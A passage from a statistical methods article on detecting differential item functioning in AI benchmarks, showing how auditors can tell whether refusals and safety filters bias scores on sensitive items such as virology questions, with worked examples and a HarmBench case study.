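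where θ is the ability estimated from the anchors and G is 1 for focal models and 0 for reference models. The coefficient β₂ is the gap between the groups at an ability of zero, and β₃ is how much that gap changes with each unit of ability. The analyst fits three versions: one with ability alone, one that adds the group and one that also adds the product of the two. If adding the group clearly improves the fit, the item shows uniform DIF. If adding the product improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

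For the constructed virology item, with the bands coded as abilities of −1, 0 and 1, the version without the product gives a group coefficient of −1.00, consistent with the Mantel-Haenszel result. Adding the product gives β₃ = −0.13 with a standard error of about 0.55, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF. Briggs shows the same pattern in real data, with a mathematics item that 28 percent of boys and 16 percent of girls answered correctly. Adding gender to a regression that already included the total score improved the fit significantly, while adding the product made almost no difference.

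Refusals should produce a negative β₃, because they lower the pass rates of strong models more than those of weak ones. But the regression assumes that the gap in logits changes linearly with ability. In the earlier example of a model that declines 40 percent of the time, a line through the gaps at abilities of −1 and 1 predicts a gap of 1.69 logits at an ability of 3, half the true gap. An auditor who finds non-uniform DIF should therefore plot the pass rates by ability, and can fit the two-step refusal model if the logs record which responses were refusals.

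### Comparing item models

Logistic regression treats the estimated abilities as exact. A likelihood-ratio test avoids this by estimating abilities and item parameters together. The analyst fits an item response model to the whole matrix twice. In the first fit, the item under test has the same difficulty and discrimination in both groups, while in the second, both parameters can differ. In both fits, each anchor has the same parameters in both groups, which keeps the groups on the same scale.

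Freeing the parameters always improves the fit at least slightly, so the test is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The test statistic is twice the increase in the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data. If the log-likelihood rises from −2,410.0 to −2,405.8, the statistic is 8.4. With two extra parameters, chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 1.5 percent of the time. Freeing only the difficulty parameter gives a test for uniform DIF.

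The Mantel-Haenszel test is the best starting point for most audits because it needs no statistical model of how items behave and its arithmetic is easy to check. Logistic regression is better if the auditor expects non-uniform DIF or wants to adjust for another variable, such as the test date. In a small sample, its estimates can become extreme when every AI model in one group passes an item. Stewart and colleagues added a penalty on large coefficients to prevent this.

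The likelihood-ratio test uses the data most fully and handles blank cells well, because it includes only the items each model answered. But it needs enough models to estimate separate parameters for each group, and Stewart and colleagues avoided it because they had so few models from each developer.

Discrimination is particularly hard to compare. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* measured how similarly items ranked across language versions of the mathematics benchmark MGSM, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues found that a one-dimensional model with equal discrimination for all items predicted held-out answers better than one with a separate discrimination value for each item. With about a hundred models or fewer, an auditor should therefore test differences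 in difficulty first and treat apparent differences in discrimination with caution.

### Correcting for the number of tests

If an auditor tests 40 unbiased items at the 5 percent level, about two will look biased by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when an analysis flags only around 5 percent of items, many of the flags could be false.

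The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 items, each p-value would have to be below 0.00125, so the virology item, with its p-value of 0.03, would no longer count as significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which the cross-language study used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/40, and flags every item up to the last one that meets its limit. The virology item would be flagged if at least 24 of the 40 items, including itself, had p-values of 0.03 or lower.

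Stewart and colleagues set their cutoff by simulation. They generated 5,000 response matrices without DIF from their fitted model, keeping the real group labels, and recorded the largest DIF statistic in each. They flagged only the items whose statistics exceeded the 95th percentile of these maximums. If no item has DIF and the fitted model is right, this cutoff gives at most a 5 percent chance of even one false alarm.

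In a comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on 398 HarmBench items, 94 items exceeded their individual 5 percent cutoffs, when chance would produce about 20. Only 13 exceeded the strict cutoff. In a comparison of closed and open models, 41 items exceeded their individual cutoffs and none exceeded the strict one. The strict cutoff makes the remaining flags more trustworthy, but it probably discards some real effects, since 94 is far more than the 20 or so expected by chance.

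The researchers also tried matching models on narrower scores, each based on one type of request: direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The number of flags fell from 13 to one. The single score may have matched the models badly. But the narrower scores came from the same items being tested, so matching on them could also have removed real differences between the developers. Separate neutral anchors avoid that ambiguity, but they may not measure the same ability as the sensitive items.

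### Testing the sensitive items as a set

Testing items one by one can miss a penalty that lowers the total score considerably. Suppose 40 sensitive items are each 0.4 logits harder for focal models, which is an ETS effect of 0.94, just inside category A. If reference models pass half of these items, focal models of equal ability pass only 40 percent, so they score 16 out of 40 instead of 20.

If each item's estimate had the same standard error as the virology item's, 0.42 logits, a single test at the 5 percent level would detect the penalty about 16 percent of the time, or about 1 percent with the Bonferroni correction for 40 tests. Averaging the 40 estimates makes the penalty far easier to detect. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of 0.07 logits, one-sixth of the penalty.

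In practice the errors are related, because every estimate uses the same models and anchors. If the errors of any two items are correlated at 0.1, the standard error of the average is 0.15, and the penalty is still 2.7 times that. In *DIF Amplification and Cancellation*, Bao, Dayton and Hendrickson use "amplification" for this situation, in which items show significant DIF as a group but no detectable DIF individually.

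SIBTEST, short for simultaneous item bias test, was designed to test such a group, or bundle. Chalmers (2016), in *A Differential Response Functioning Framework for Understanding Item, Bundle, and Test Bias*, describes the calculation. The analyst matches models on the number of anchor items they got right, c, and compares how many sensitive items the two groups got right at each value:

β = Σ p(c) × [reference average at c − focal average at c]

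p(c) is the share of focal models with anchor score c, although some versions use the share of all models. The result is how many fewer sensitive items focal models answer correctly, on average, than reference models with the same anchor score. To get the standard error, the analyst first divides each group's variance at c by its number of models at c, adds the two results, and multiplies by p(c)². The standard error is the square root of the sum of these values over all c.

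Suppose there are 20 sensitive items and three levels of anchor score, with 20 models from each group at each level. Reference models average 8, 12 and 16 right answers on the sensitive items, and focal models average 7, 10.5 and 14. The gaps are 1, 1.5 and 2, so β, their average, is 1.5 items out of 20. If the standard deviation within each group and level is 3 items, the standard error of β is 0.55. β is then 2.7 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.006.

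SIBTEST also corrects for measurement error in the anchor scores. Suppose the reference group averages 24 on the anchors, the focal group averages 30, and the scores have a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80 percent of their variation reflects real differences. If a model from each group scores 27, the reference model was probably a little lucky and the focal model a little unlucky. The best estimates of their true scores are 24 + 0.8 × 3 = 26.4 for the reference model and 30 − 0.8 × 3 = 27.6 for the focal model. Treating them as equally able would hide part of any penalty on the focal group, so SIBTEST adjusts each group's average on the questions being tested before comparing the two.

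SIBTEST's main drawback is that it needs several models from each group at each anchor score. In simulations by Cichrová and colleagues, its results for single items were erratic in samples of 200 or fewer. They recommend it only for samples of at least 500, and few audits will have that many models.

### A joint regression

A regression on all the answers at once can use a smaller pool more efficiently:

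logit P = θ(model) − b(item) − δ × sensitive × focal

"Sensitive" is 1 for sensitive items and 0 for neutral ones, and "focal" is 1 for focal models and 0 for reference models, so the penalty δ applies only when a focal model attempts a sensitive item. θ captures general differences between models, and b captures differences in difficulty between items. δ is therefore the excess gap from the comparison with neutral controls, estimated from individual answers rather than group averages. The neutral items keep the groups on the same scale because the equation allows no group difference on them.

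This basic version treats the items and models as a fixed list, so it can make the result look too certain. A single item that a filter always blocks could account for much of δ, and ten versions of one model would count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Random effects deal with this by treating the items and model families as samples from larger populations, and estimating how much they vary:

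logit P = θ(model) − b(item) − [δ + u(item)] × sensitive × focal + v(family) × sensitive

The term u(item) lets the penalty vary by item around an average of δ, and v(family) lets each family, safeguarded or not, be unusually good or bad at sensitive subjects. If the reference families already differ widely on virology relative to their other scores, a moderate gap for the focal families is weak evidence that safeguards had an effect. The abilities and difficulties can also be random effects.

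*AI Cartography* (2026) uses a related statistical model for AI benchmarks. It explains abilities partly by model size and adds a random effect for each contributor, because models from the same contributor are not independent. An audit also needs a random effect on the gap between sensitive and neutral items, since one on overall ability doesn't account for model families that are weak only in sensitive subjects.

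### When opposite shifts cancel

Testing items together can also hide bias. Suppose filters make 20 pathogen questions 0.5 logits harder for the focal models, while extra training on code makes 20 software-exploit questions 0.5 logits easier for them. The average shift over the 40 items is zero, so both SIBTEST and the joint regression would probably find nothing. Chalmers notes that when shifts cancel completely, the total score may be unbiased even though individual items are not. But an auditor who uses the pathogen score to judge a model's danger would still underestimate that danger.

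To guard against this, the auditor can divide the sensitive items into bundles by subject before looking at the results, and estimate a separate δ for each bundle. Stout, Bolt and colleagues developed a method of this kind for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, to isolate the conceptual causes of DIF (*Development of a SIBTEST Bundle Methodology for Improving Test Equity*). The auditor can also check the spread of u(item) in the joint regression. In the example, it would be about 0.5 logits around an average of zero, whereas a benchmark without bias would show almost no spread.

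Shifts can also cancel across ability levels, even within a single subject. If focal models do better than reference models at low ability and worse at high ability, the gaps can average to zero. A variant called crossing SIBTEST estimates where the two groups' curves cross and reverses the sign of the gaps on one side, so that they no longer cancel. In the joint regression, a term that lets δ change with ability serves the same purpose.

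## Telling bias from a second ability

A flag on a virology item means focal models pass it less often than reference models of the same estimated ability. Safeguards could cause this, but so could a real gap in specialist knowledge. If a developer's models are good at biology in general but comparatively poor at virology, their low virology scores are accurate.

Chen and Jin (2018), in *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data*, give a formula for how a second ability creates DIF. Let θ be general biology and η virology, with R for the reference group and F for the focal group. If both abilities are equally spread out in both groups and have the same correlation ρ, then among models with the same θ, the groups' average virology ability differs by

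(mean η of R − mean η of F) − ρ × (mean θ of R − mean θ of F)

Suppose reference models average 0 in both biology and virology, focal models average 1.0 in biology and 0.2 in virology, and the two abilities have a correlation of 0.6. The difference is (0 − 0.2) − 0.6 × (0 − 1.0), or 0.4. The focal models are better at virology on average, but worse than reference models that match them in biology. A DIF analysis that matched models on biology would tend to flag the virology items even if no model refused anything.

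More data can make this problem worse. Chen and Jin simulated tests in which half the anchor items measured one ability and half measured another, with a correlation of only 0.2 between them. When the groups differed in ability, matching on the total score produced far too many false alarms for an unbiased item that measured one ability, and the false alarm rate rose with the sample size. Someone strong in the first ability and weak in the second can get the same total score as someone with the opposite profile. Matching on a separate score for each ability kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5 percent.

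### Flags on intended content

In school testing, many flags seem to reflect subtopics the test was meant to cover. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) studied 42,180 English and mathematics items written for US state tests in grades 3 to 11. For each of eight pairs of groups, they trained a language model to predict an item's DIF from its text, then used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the words that contributed to it. The text explained 32 percent of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4 percent between Native American and white students, where the samples were smallest.

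Words associated with an advantage for girls included "summarize", "inference" and "narrator", while those for boys included "rounded", "nearest" and "decay". Most of these words belong to skills that the tests deliberately include. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score. Boys would then do better on the other items, but the analysis flags the writing items because there are fewer of them. The same could happen on a biology benchmark with 20 virology items and 80 others. If the groups had different strengths, the analysis would mainly flag the virology items.

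The study doesn't show what share of flags is harmless. Its conclusion comes from the researchers' reading of word lists that also contained "a" and "two", and they warn that the associations aren't causal. If one group is better at reading stories, for example, deleting the phrase "read the following story" may change nothing. The item writers had followed fairness guidelines, which probably kept out the most obvious bias. Bias could account for many more of the flags on a benchmark that nobody had screened for content that triggers filters.

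### Three levels of invariance

To find out which comparisons between groups are legitimate, researchers usually test for measurement invariance in three steps. They start from a factor model, which expresses the score on an item as

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

Cole and Lacey explain in *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing* that the loading is how much the predicted score rises with each unit of ability, and the intercept is the predicted score at an ability of zero. The two-parameter logistic model has the same structure in logits. Since a(θ − b) = aθ − ab, the discrimination a acts as the loading and −ab as the intercept.

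The first level, configural invariance, requires the same number of abilities in both groups, with the same items depending on each. If it holds, the benchmark has the same structure for both groups, but an auditor can't yet compare their scores. If it fails, no comparison of scale scores is possible, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*. Sensitive items would violate configural invariance if virology items clustered with other biology items among reference models but formed a separate cluster among focal models, where passing them depended mostly on whether the model answered. A single biology score would then measure knowledge in one group and a mixture of knowledge and willingness to answer in the other.

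Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that one more unit of ability means the same in both groups. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that researchers can then compare covariances and regression slopes. An auditor could test whether biology ability rises equally fast with model size in both groups, but could not tell which group is better at biology.

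Refusals can easily break this level. In the earlier example of a model that declines 40 percent of the time, the item's true discrimination is 1.5, but counting refusals as wrong makes it appear to be about 1.2 between abilities of −1 and 1 and about 0.4 between 1 and 3. Unequal loadings are the usual way to represent non-uniform DIF.

Comparing the groups' average abilities requires at least scalar invariance, according to *The latent structure of depressive symptoms*. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* interprets as equal item difficulties. A leaderboard that ranks safeguarded and unsafeguarded models together also depends on scalar invariance. If it fails on the sensitive items while the loadings stay equal, focal models need more ability to reach the same pass rate, which is uniform DIF. Safeguards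 could cause this by making answers slightly less complete.

Each failure shows how the items behave differently, but not why. If focal models really know less virology and the analyst assumes a single biology ability, the intercepts of the virology items will look too low, as they would under bias. So the auditor needs to check whether one ability is enough to describe the answers.

### Testing for one ability or two

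To test whether the sensitive items measure a second ability, an analyst fits two statistical models to the response matrix. The first gives each AI model a single ability for all items. The second gives it one ability for the neutral items and another for the sensitive ones, and estimates how strongly the two abilities correlate. A correlation close to 1 means they are practically interchangeable.

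Adding an ability to a statistical model almost always improves its fit to the data it was trained on, even when the improvement is only noise. The analyst therefore hides some of the answers, often a fifth, during fitting and tests how well each statistical model predicts them. The usual measure is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual outcome. Lower values are better, and predicting 50 percent every time gives 0.69.

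Even if two abilities predict responses better than one, the second may not be knowledge. A tendency to refuse affects many sensitive items at once, so it can look just like an ability in the response matrix. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a single benchmark can't separate an unobserved nuisance like this from the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Running the test on the reference models alone, using only items they answered, can reduce the ambiguity. A second ability is plausible if virology still separates from the rest of biology, but safeguards are the more likely explanation if the separation appears only when the focal models are included. However, the test may miss a real second ability if the reference group is small.

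Model size can also hide a second ability. Larger models do better at most things, so almost all scores rise together when a pool mixes sizes. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that seemed to reflect size. That factor disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for size separately, and this model also fit the data better after adjusting for complexity. A strong general factor is therefore weak evidence that biology and virology are one ability, and an auditor should check whether scores on the two also rise and fall together among models of similar size.

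### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues tested HarmBench this way to find out whether it measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used published results from HELM Safety, a Stanford suite of safety benchmarks. Three of the four relevant datasets were too easy to be informative, with average pass rates of 92 to 94 percent. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67 percent, which left enough variation to analyze.

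The data covered 81 models and 398 items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two AI judges rated each response, which passed only if both gave it a perfect safety score. The researchers hid a fifth of the pass/fail results, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and repeated this for five random splits. The table's last column converts the log-loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the statistical model gave to the actual outcome.

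| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden answers | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, separate discriminations | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, equal discriminations | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, separate discriminations and minimum pass rates | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten abilities, items not assigned in advance | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three abilities, one per type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
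| Seven abilities, one per subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The first row is a poor baseline, probably because 81 models are too few to estimate a separate discrimination for every item. A fairer comparison is between the best single-ability model (0.322) and the three-ability model (0.258). The three-ability model did better in all five splits, by 0.060 to 0.067. It also had fewer fitted quantities (1,039 against 1,275), so greater flexibility can't explain its advantage.

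HarmBench therefore measures more than one thing, though a single ability still predicts a lot. Predicting from the overall pass rate alone gives a log-loss of about 0.63. A one-ability model lowers this by 0.31, and a three-ability model lowers it by a further 0.06. The seven-ability model predicted only slightly better than that and needed over 300 more fitted parameters, so Stewart and colleagues preferred the three-ability model.

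The copyright items stood out most. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on embedded requests, but at only 0.45 with ability on copyright items. The correlation between embedded requests and copyright items was 0.60. The researchers attribute this to memorization, since a model can reproduce a protected text only if it memorized the text in training. A model that can't recall a song's lyrics will pass the item even if it would have been willing to reproduce them.

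Copyright doesn't account for all of the separation. When the researchers removed the copyright items, using two abilities instead of one lowered the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, and two abilities again did better in every split. The difference is small, and they don't claim that it establishes two distinct traits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also found more than one dimension across eight safety benchmarks. Three broad abilities, which it called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent of the variation between models.

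The number of abilities also affected the comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models described earlier. At the strict cutoff, matching within each type of request reduced the Mantel-Haenszel flags from 13 to 1 and the logistic regression flags from 17 to 2. Matching within the seven subjects left 2 Mantel-Haenszel flags and 4 regression flags on cybercrime items, and 1 regression flag on a misinformation item.

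The developer differences are probably less fragile than the fall from 13 to 1 makes them look. At the looser cutoff, set separately for each item, the Mantel-Haenszel flags fell only from 94 to 50, and chance alone would produce about 20. Narrower matching removed more than half of the excess, but about 30 more items than expected still differed between the developers.

### Why narrower matching can hide real bias

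As Stewart and colleagues caution, the narrower matching may have hidden real differences between the developers. The same thing could happen in an audit of a biology benchmark. Suppose safeguards make each of 20 virology items 1 logit harder for focal models and leave the neutral items unaffected:

1. The auditor matches models on the neutral items and finds a penalty of 1 logit on every virology item.
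2. A critic objects that virology is a separate ability and that the focal models may simply be worse at it. The auditor therefore matches models on their virology scores instead.
3. Those scores come from the same 20 items, so safeguards have already lowered every focal model's estimate by 1 logit. Each focal model now gets compared with reference models that know less virology than it does.
4. The matched models pass each item equally often, and all the flags disappear.

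Now suppose there are no safeguards, and the focal models' virology ability really is 1 logit lower than that of reference models with the same biology ability. Both analyses give the same results as before. An analyst who matches on biology would therefore mistake this gap in knowledge for bias, and one who matches on virology would make the opposite mistake when the cause is bias. A factor model with a separate virology ability has the same problem, because a lower group average on that ability fits the data as well as a shift in all the intercepts.

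*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* describes a similar difficulty in comparing language versions of a benchmark. Matching on ability is poorly defined there because the language changes how well models do overall.

Narrow matching can still detect an uneven penalty. If safeguards make ten of the virology items 1.5 logits harder and the other ten 0.5 logits harder, matching on virology removes the average penalty of 1 logit. The first ten items then appear 0.5 logits too hard for focal models, and the other ten 0.5 logits too easy. An item that is still flagged after narrow matching, like the cybercrime items, therefore behaves differently from others on its subject. An unflagged item may still carry the average penalty.

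Matching on both biology and virology worked in Chen and Jin's simulations because all the anchors were free of DIF. An auditor would need virology items that safeguards don't affect. The auditor would also need far more models than most audits have, because even with DIF-free anchors and 250 test-takers in each group, the method detected a 0.5-logit shift only about half the time.

### Checks on the cause of a flag

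Most research on DIF concentrates on detecting it, as *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* points out. Finding the cause requires evidence from outside the response matrix. AI auditors have an advantage because they can sometimes change the test-taker. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends testing what causes a model's scores through interventions such as changing its training data or fine-tuning.

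An auditor can compare the same weights with and without safeguards. Both versions have the same knowledge, so if the gap on the flagged items closes when the filters are off, the filters caused it. If the gap remains, the model could lack the knowledge, or it could have learned in training to refuse, which switching off a filter doesn't change. The HELM Safety data list two of IBM's Granite 4.0 models both with and without a safety filter called Guardian, and these pairs might suit this check. To test for trained refusals, the auditor needs a version of the model modified to refuse less. David and Gervais found that such a modification can also change how well a model does ordinary tasks, so the neutral items have to stay in the comparison.

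**Refusal records can help distinguish bias from a second ability.** If focal models refuse the flagged items often and the unflagged ones rarely, refusals are a likely cause of the flags. But a refusal doesn't show that the model would have answered correctly, since a model that declines virology questions may also know little virology. If the records contain no refusals or blocks, a gap in knowledge becomes more likely, though the model may have given a less complete answer or a fallback model may have answered instead. The records should therefore include the full response and the name of the model that produced it.

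An auditor can reword the item neutrally. A model that passes only the neutral version has the knowledge, while failure on both versions could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that a safeguard responds to the subject. The auditor should also give both versions to the reference models, because the new wording may be easier for every model. Only a larger improvement in the focal group than in the reference models points to safeguards.

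**One test is whether the gap persists among answered items.** Suppose reference models answer every flagged item and pass 70 percent, while focal models refuse 30 percent and pass 45 percent. Focal models are then right on 64 percent of the items they answer (45/70), and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 6. Refusals apparently explain most of the gap, unless focal models mainly refuse questions they would have got wrong. If they would have failed every refused item, their true pass rate is still 45 percent and the whole gap reflects knowledge. A gap that persists among answered items suggests weaker knowledge or less detailed answers, but refusals or blocks could still be the only cause. For example, if focal models would also pass 70 percent of the items, but a filter blocks 30 percent and every blocked answer is correct, accuracy on the rest falls to 57 percent (40/70).

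Safeguards and a real second ability can both contribute to the same flag, so the auditor should estimate the size of each effect. Suppose focal models have a penalty of 1 logit on the virology items, and it falls to 0.4 when the filters are off. The filters then account for 0.6 logits. If the unfiltered models still refuse some items, trained refusals may explain part of the remaining 0.4. If they answer everything in full and the penalty stays at 0.4 under neutral wording, the remainder is more likely due to weaker knowledge of virology. In that case, correcting the score by the full logit would overstate what the models know.

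## Few models, related models and false alarms

Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) were developed for exams that thousands of people take. The university entrance exam described earlier had 40 items and more than 4,800 test takers. AI data usually cover only tens or hundreds of models, but up to thousands of items. Extra items help to measure each model's ability, but the precision of an item's estimated difficulty depends mainly on how many models answered it (*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 2026).

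With n models per group and about half of each group passing an item, the gap between the groups has a standard error of at most √(8/n) logits. That is 0.13 logits for groups of 500 and 0.63 for groups of 20. With 20 models per group, an item has to look about 1.2 logits harder for the focal group before the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. Stewart and colleagues compared two developer groups, the smaller of which had only 11 models.

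The models' abilities also tend to cluster, while many standard tools assume they follow a bell curve. If most focal models are at the top of the scale and most reference models are in the middle, few models have a counterpart of equal ability in the other group, and the result depends heavily on those few.

### What the estimation tools can handle

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well item response models cope with such data. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three item response models, so they knew the true values. They then compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions:

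- Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item parameters that best explain the answers, averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters, which is thorough but slow.
- Variational inference replaces those draws with a faster approximation.
- A pseudo-Siamese estimator uses a neural network with separate branches for models and items.

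The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could run, but their rankings and item estimates were unreliable when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Both problems therefore arise when a large benchmark is used with few models.

No single sample size is safe for every analysis. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, cites simulations as evidence that 30 models are too few to recover item parameters well. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives 200 as the conventional minimum for a stable two-parameter model, slightly more than the 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. The instruction-following paper itself used 15 models, and its two-parameter fit did not stabilize. Estimated abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, although a gap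 of 10 logits already means odds of 22,000 to one.

Discrimination is hard to estimate even with a larger pool of models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used about 100 models and fitted their answers in two ways. In the simplest item response model, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.93 on average. In the two-parameter model, the discrimination estimates correlated at only 0.13, because variational inference had pushed them toward zero. An auditor who relied on discrimination could get a different list of biased items by switching software.

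One remedy is to put priors on the parameters. A prior specifies which values are plausible before the analyst sees the data, and it pulls extreme estimates toward those values. The 15-model fit had a penalty of this kind only on discrimination, and the software compensated by inflating the abilities and difficulties, so all three parameters need a prior. With few models, the prior can strongly influence the answer, so the auditor should check whether the conclusion holds under wider and narrower priors. Bulut also follows Jiang and colleagues' advice to simulate data from one's own fitted model and check whether the analysis recovers the parameter values used in the simulation.

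### How many independent models there are

Models are often close relatives. They may share training data or a developer, or be fine-tuned versions of the same weights. If one member of a family has an odd weakness on an item, the others probably have it too, so six versions of one model provide much less information than six unrelated models. A standard formula gives the effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

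Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between results from models in the same family on an item, after matching on ability. For 60 models in families of six with a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the 60 models provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they would provide as much as 40 would.

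Adding more versions of the same models soon stops helping. Ten families with a within-family correlation of 0.5 can never provide more information than 20 independent models, however many versions each has.

Accounting for related models can make a significant result inconclusive. The virology item used earlier to illustrate the Mantel-Haenszel test was 1 logit harder for the focal group, with a standard error of 0.42 and a p-value of about 0.03. That calculation treated all 60 models in each group as independent. If they came in families of six, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the standard error would grow by a factor of √3.5, to 0.79, and the p-value would rise above 0.2.

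The formula assumes that each family falls entirely within one group. If the auditor can run the same weights with and without safeguards, most of the family's peculiarities cancel in the subtraction, so the models' relatedness makes the comparison more precise.

Many models on public leaderboards are related. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed 1,000 open-weight models and found 869 distinct sets of weights and only 50 combinations of family and size. Removing the duplicates changed the correlations by at most 0.002. The redundancy had exaggerated the certainty of the results but not the size of the effects.

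On agent benchmarks, models can also resemble each other because they run in the same scaffold, the program that supplies a model's tools and prompts. Bulut studied 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, in which 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. Scaffolds seemed to account for 38 percent of the variation in ability. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, scaffolds accounted for 14 percent, with a wide margin of error. If every safeguarded model in an audit runs in its developer's own scaffold, auditors can mistake an effect of the scaffold for an effect of the safeguards.

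A small pool is also sensitive to faulty data. Bulut found two runs whose task files marked most or all tasks as failed, contradicting their published scores. Leaving them in would have raised one variance estimate from 0.29 to 1.67. A run that a filter blocked throughout would look much the same, so the auditor needs to check the logs before deleting such a run.

### Flags with no safety cause

DIF is common even on questions that should not trigger safeguards. In the cross-language study, the same 102 small open-weight models answered each of the 250 MGSM mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. The researchers used the 63 most stable problems as anchors and tested the other 187 for DIF. On average, 48.3 percent of the tested problems showed significant DIF, with a range across languages from 34 percent to 63 percent (for Swahili and Telugu). Translation is a more likely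 cause than safeguards, since these are school mathematics problems.

The average shift of 1.14 logits ignores direction, so random error inflates it. With 102 models, though, random error would contribute only about 0.2 logits on an item of medium difficulty. How the researchers chose their anchors matters more for the flag rate, because it left the less stable items for testing. If none of the 63 anchors had DIF, the rate across all 250 problems would be about 36 percent.

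Differences between model families give a closer comparison for an audit of safeguards. Paquin and Jain matched open-weight models on ability, compared three families with Llama on MMLU, and counted the items with at least moderate DIF on the Educational Testing Service's scale. The table also includes the chemistry test described earlier.

| Comparison | Items flagged |
|---|---|
| MGSM, ten languages against English | 48.3% |
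| MMLU, six languages against English | 31.8% |
| MMLU, Yi against Llama | 30.2% |
| MMLU, Mixtral against Llama | 42.9% |
| MMLU, Solar against Llama | 44.9% |
| School chemistry, chatbots against students | 45% (10 of 22) |

The studies used different rules for flagging items, so small differences between the rows mean little. But finding DIF in 40 percent of virology items would be ordinary for an AI benchmark. Before attributing that rate to safety content, an auditor has to show that the DIF test flags sensitive items more often than matched neutral ones.

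Suppose a DIF test flags 20 of 40 sensitive items and 18 of 40 matched neutral items. The difference is 5 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, even if the items are independent, so there is no sign that sensitive content matters. If the test flagged only 8 of the neutral items, the difference would be 30 points, about three times its standard error. It's best to count only flags against the focal group, because ordinary DIF can favor either group, while safeguards should mostly lower scores.

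An audit needs a set of matched neutral items that is separate from the anchors and goes through the same tests as the sensitive items. Purifying the anchors removes items with DIF, so the remaining anchors will show little of it by construction, and almost any other set of items will look biased in comparison.

Comparison items should also match the safety-relevant items in subject. In all three of Paquin and Jain's family comparisons, the flag rate was more than 7 points higher for science and mathematics items than for other items. Comparing virology items with history items could therefore show an excess of that size even if the models had no safeguards.

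### Shuffling labels and resampling families

Shuffling the labels shows how large an excess could arise by chance. The auditor first calculates the excess, which is how much larger the focal group's average penalty is on the sensitive items than on the matched neutral ones. A program then reassigns the "sensitive" labels at random within each matched set, recalculates the excess, and repeats this several thousand times. If only 1 percent of the shuffles produce an excess at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

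Items on the same subject aren't independent, but shuffling labels item by item treats them as if they were. Paquin and Jain asked whether features of a question's text predicted its difficulty better in science and mathematics than in other subjects. When they shuffled the labels of single items, the difference appeared highly significant (p < 0.0001). When they shuffled whole subjects, the range of chance results was 3.2 times as wide, and the p-value was 0.08.

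If the sensitive items all come from one subject out of ten, shuffling whole subjects can't give a p-value below 0.1. Closely matched pairs avoid this problem, because the program can swap the labels within each pair. Five independent pairs allow 32 arrangements, and ten allow 1,024.

The study of close rankings by Zheng and Yang shows why a chance baseline is necessary. Scoring only on low-DIF items reversed 30.9 percent of close pairs on HellaSwag and 33.8 percent on WinoGrande, two tests of commonsense reasoning. Scoring on random subsets of items reversed a median of 11.4 percent on HellaSwag and 34.7 percent on WinoGrande, so only HellaSwag showed an effect of DIF.

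Shuffling labels treats the pool of models as fixed, so it can't show whether the result would hold for other models. To check that, the auditor can resample whole families of models, drawing them at random with replacement, keeping the number in each group the same, and recalculating the excess penalty each time. The spread of the results gives a standard error that accounts for relatedness. Resampling single models would treat related models as independent and make the estimate look too precise.

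With few families, even this can be too optimistic. Bulut simulated leaderboards with 15 models and six scaffolds. The 95 percent intervals for the ability of an untested pairing contained the true value only 82 to 92 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore also recalculate the average with each family left out in turn. Suppose six focal families have penalties of 2.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 logits. The average is 0.5, but without the first family it is 0.12. The auditor has then found a problem in one family and little evidence about safeguards in general.

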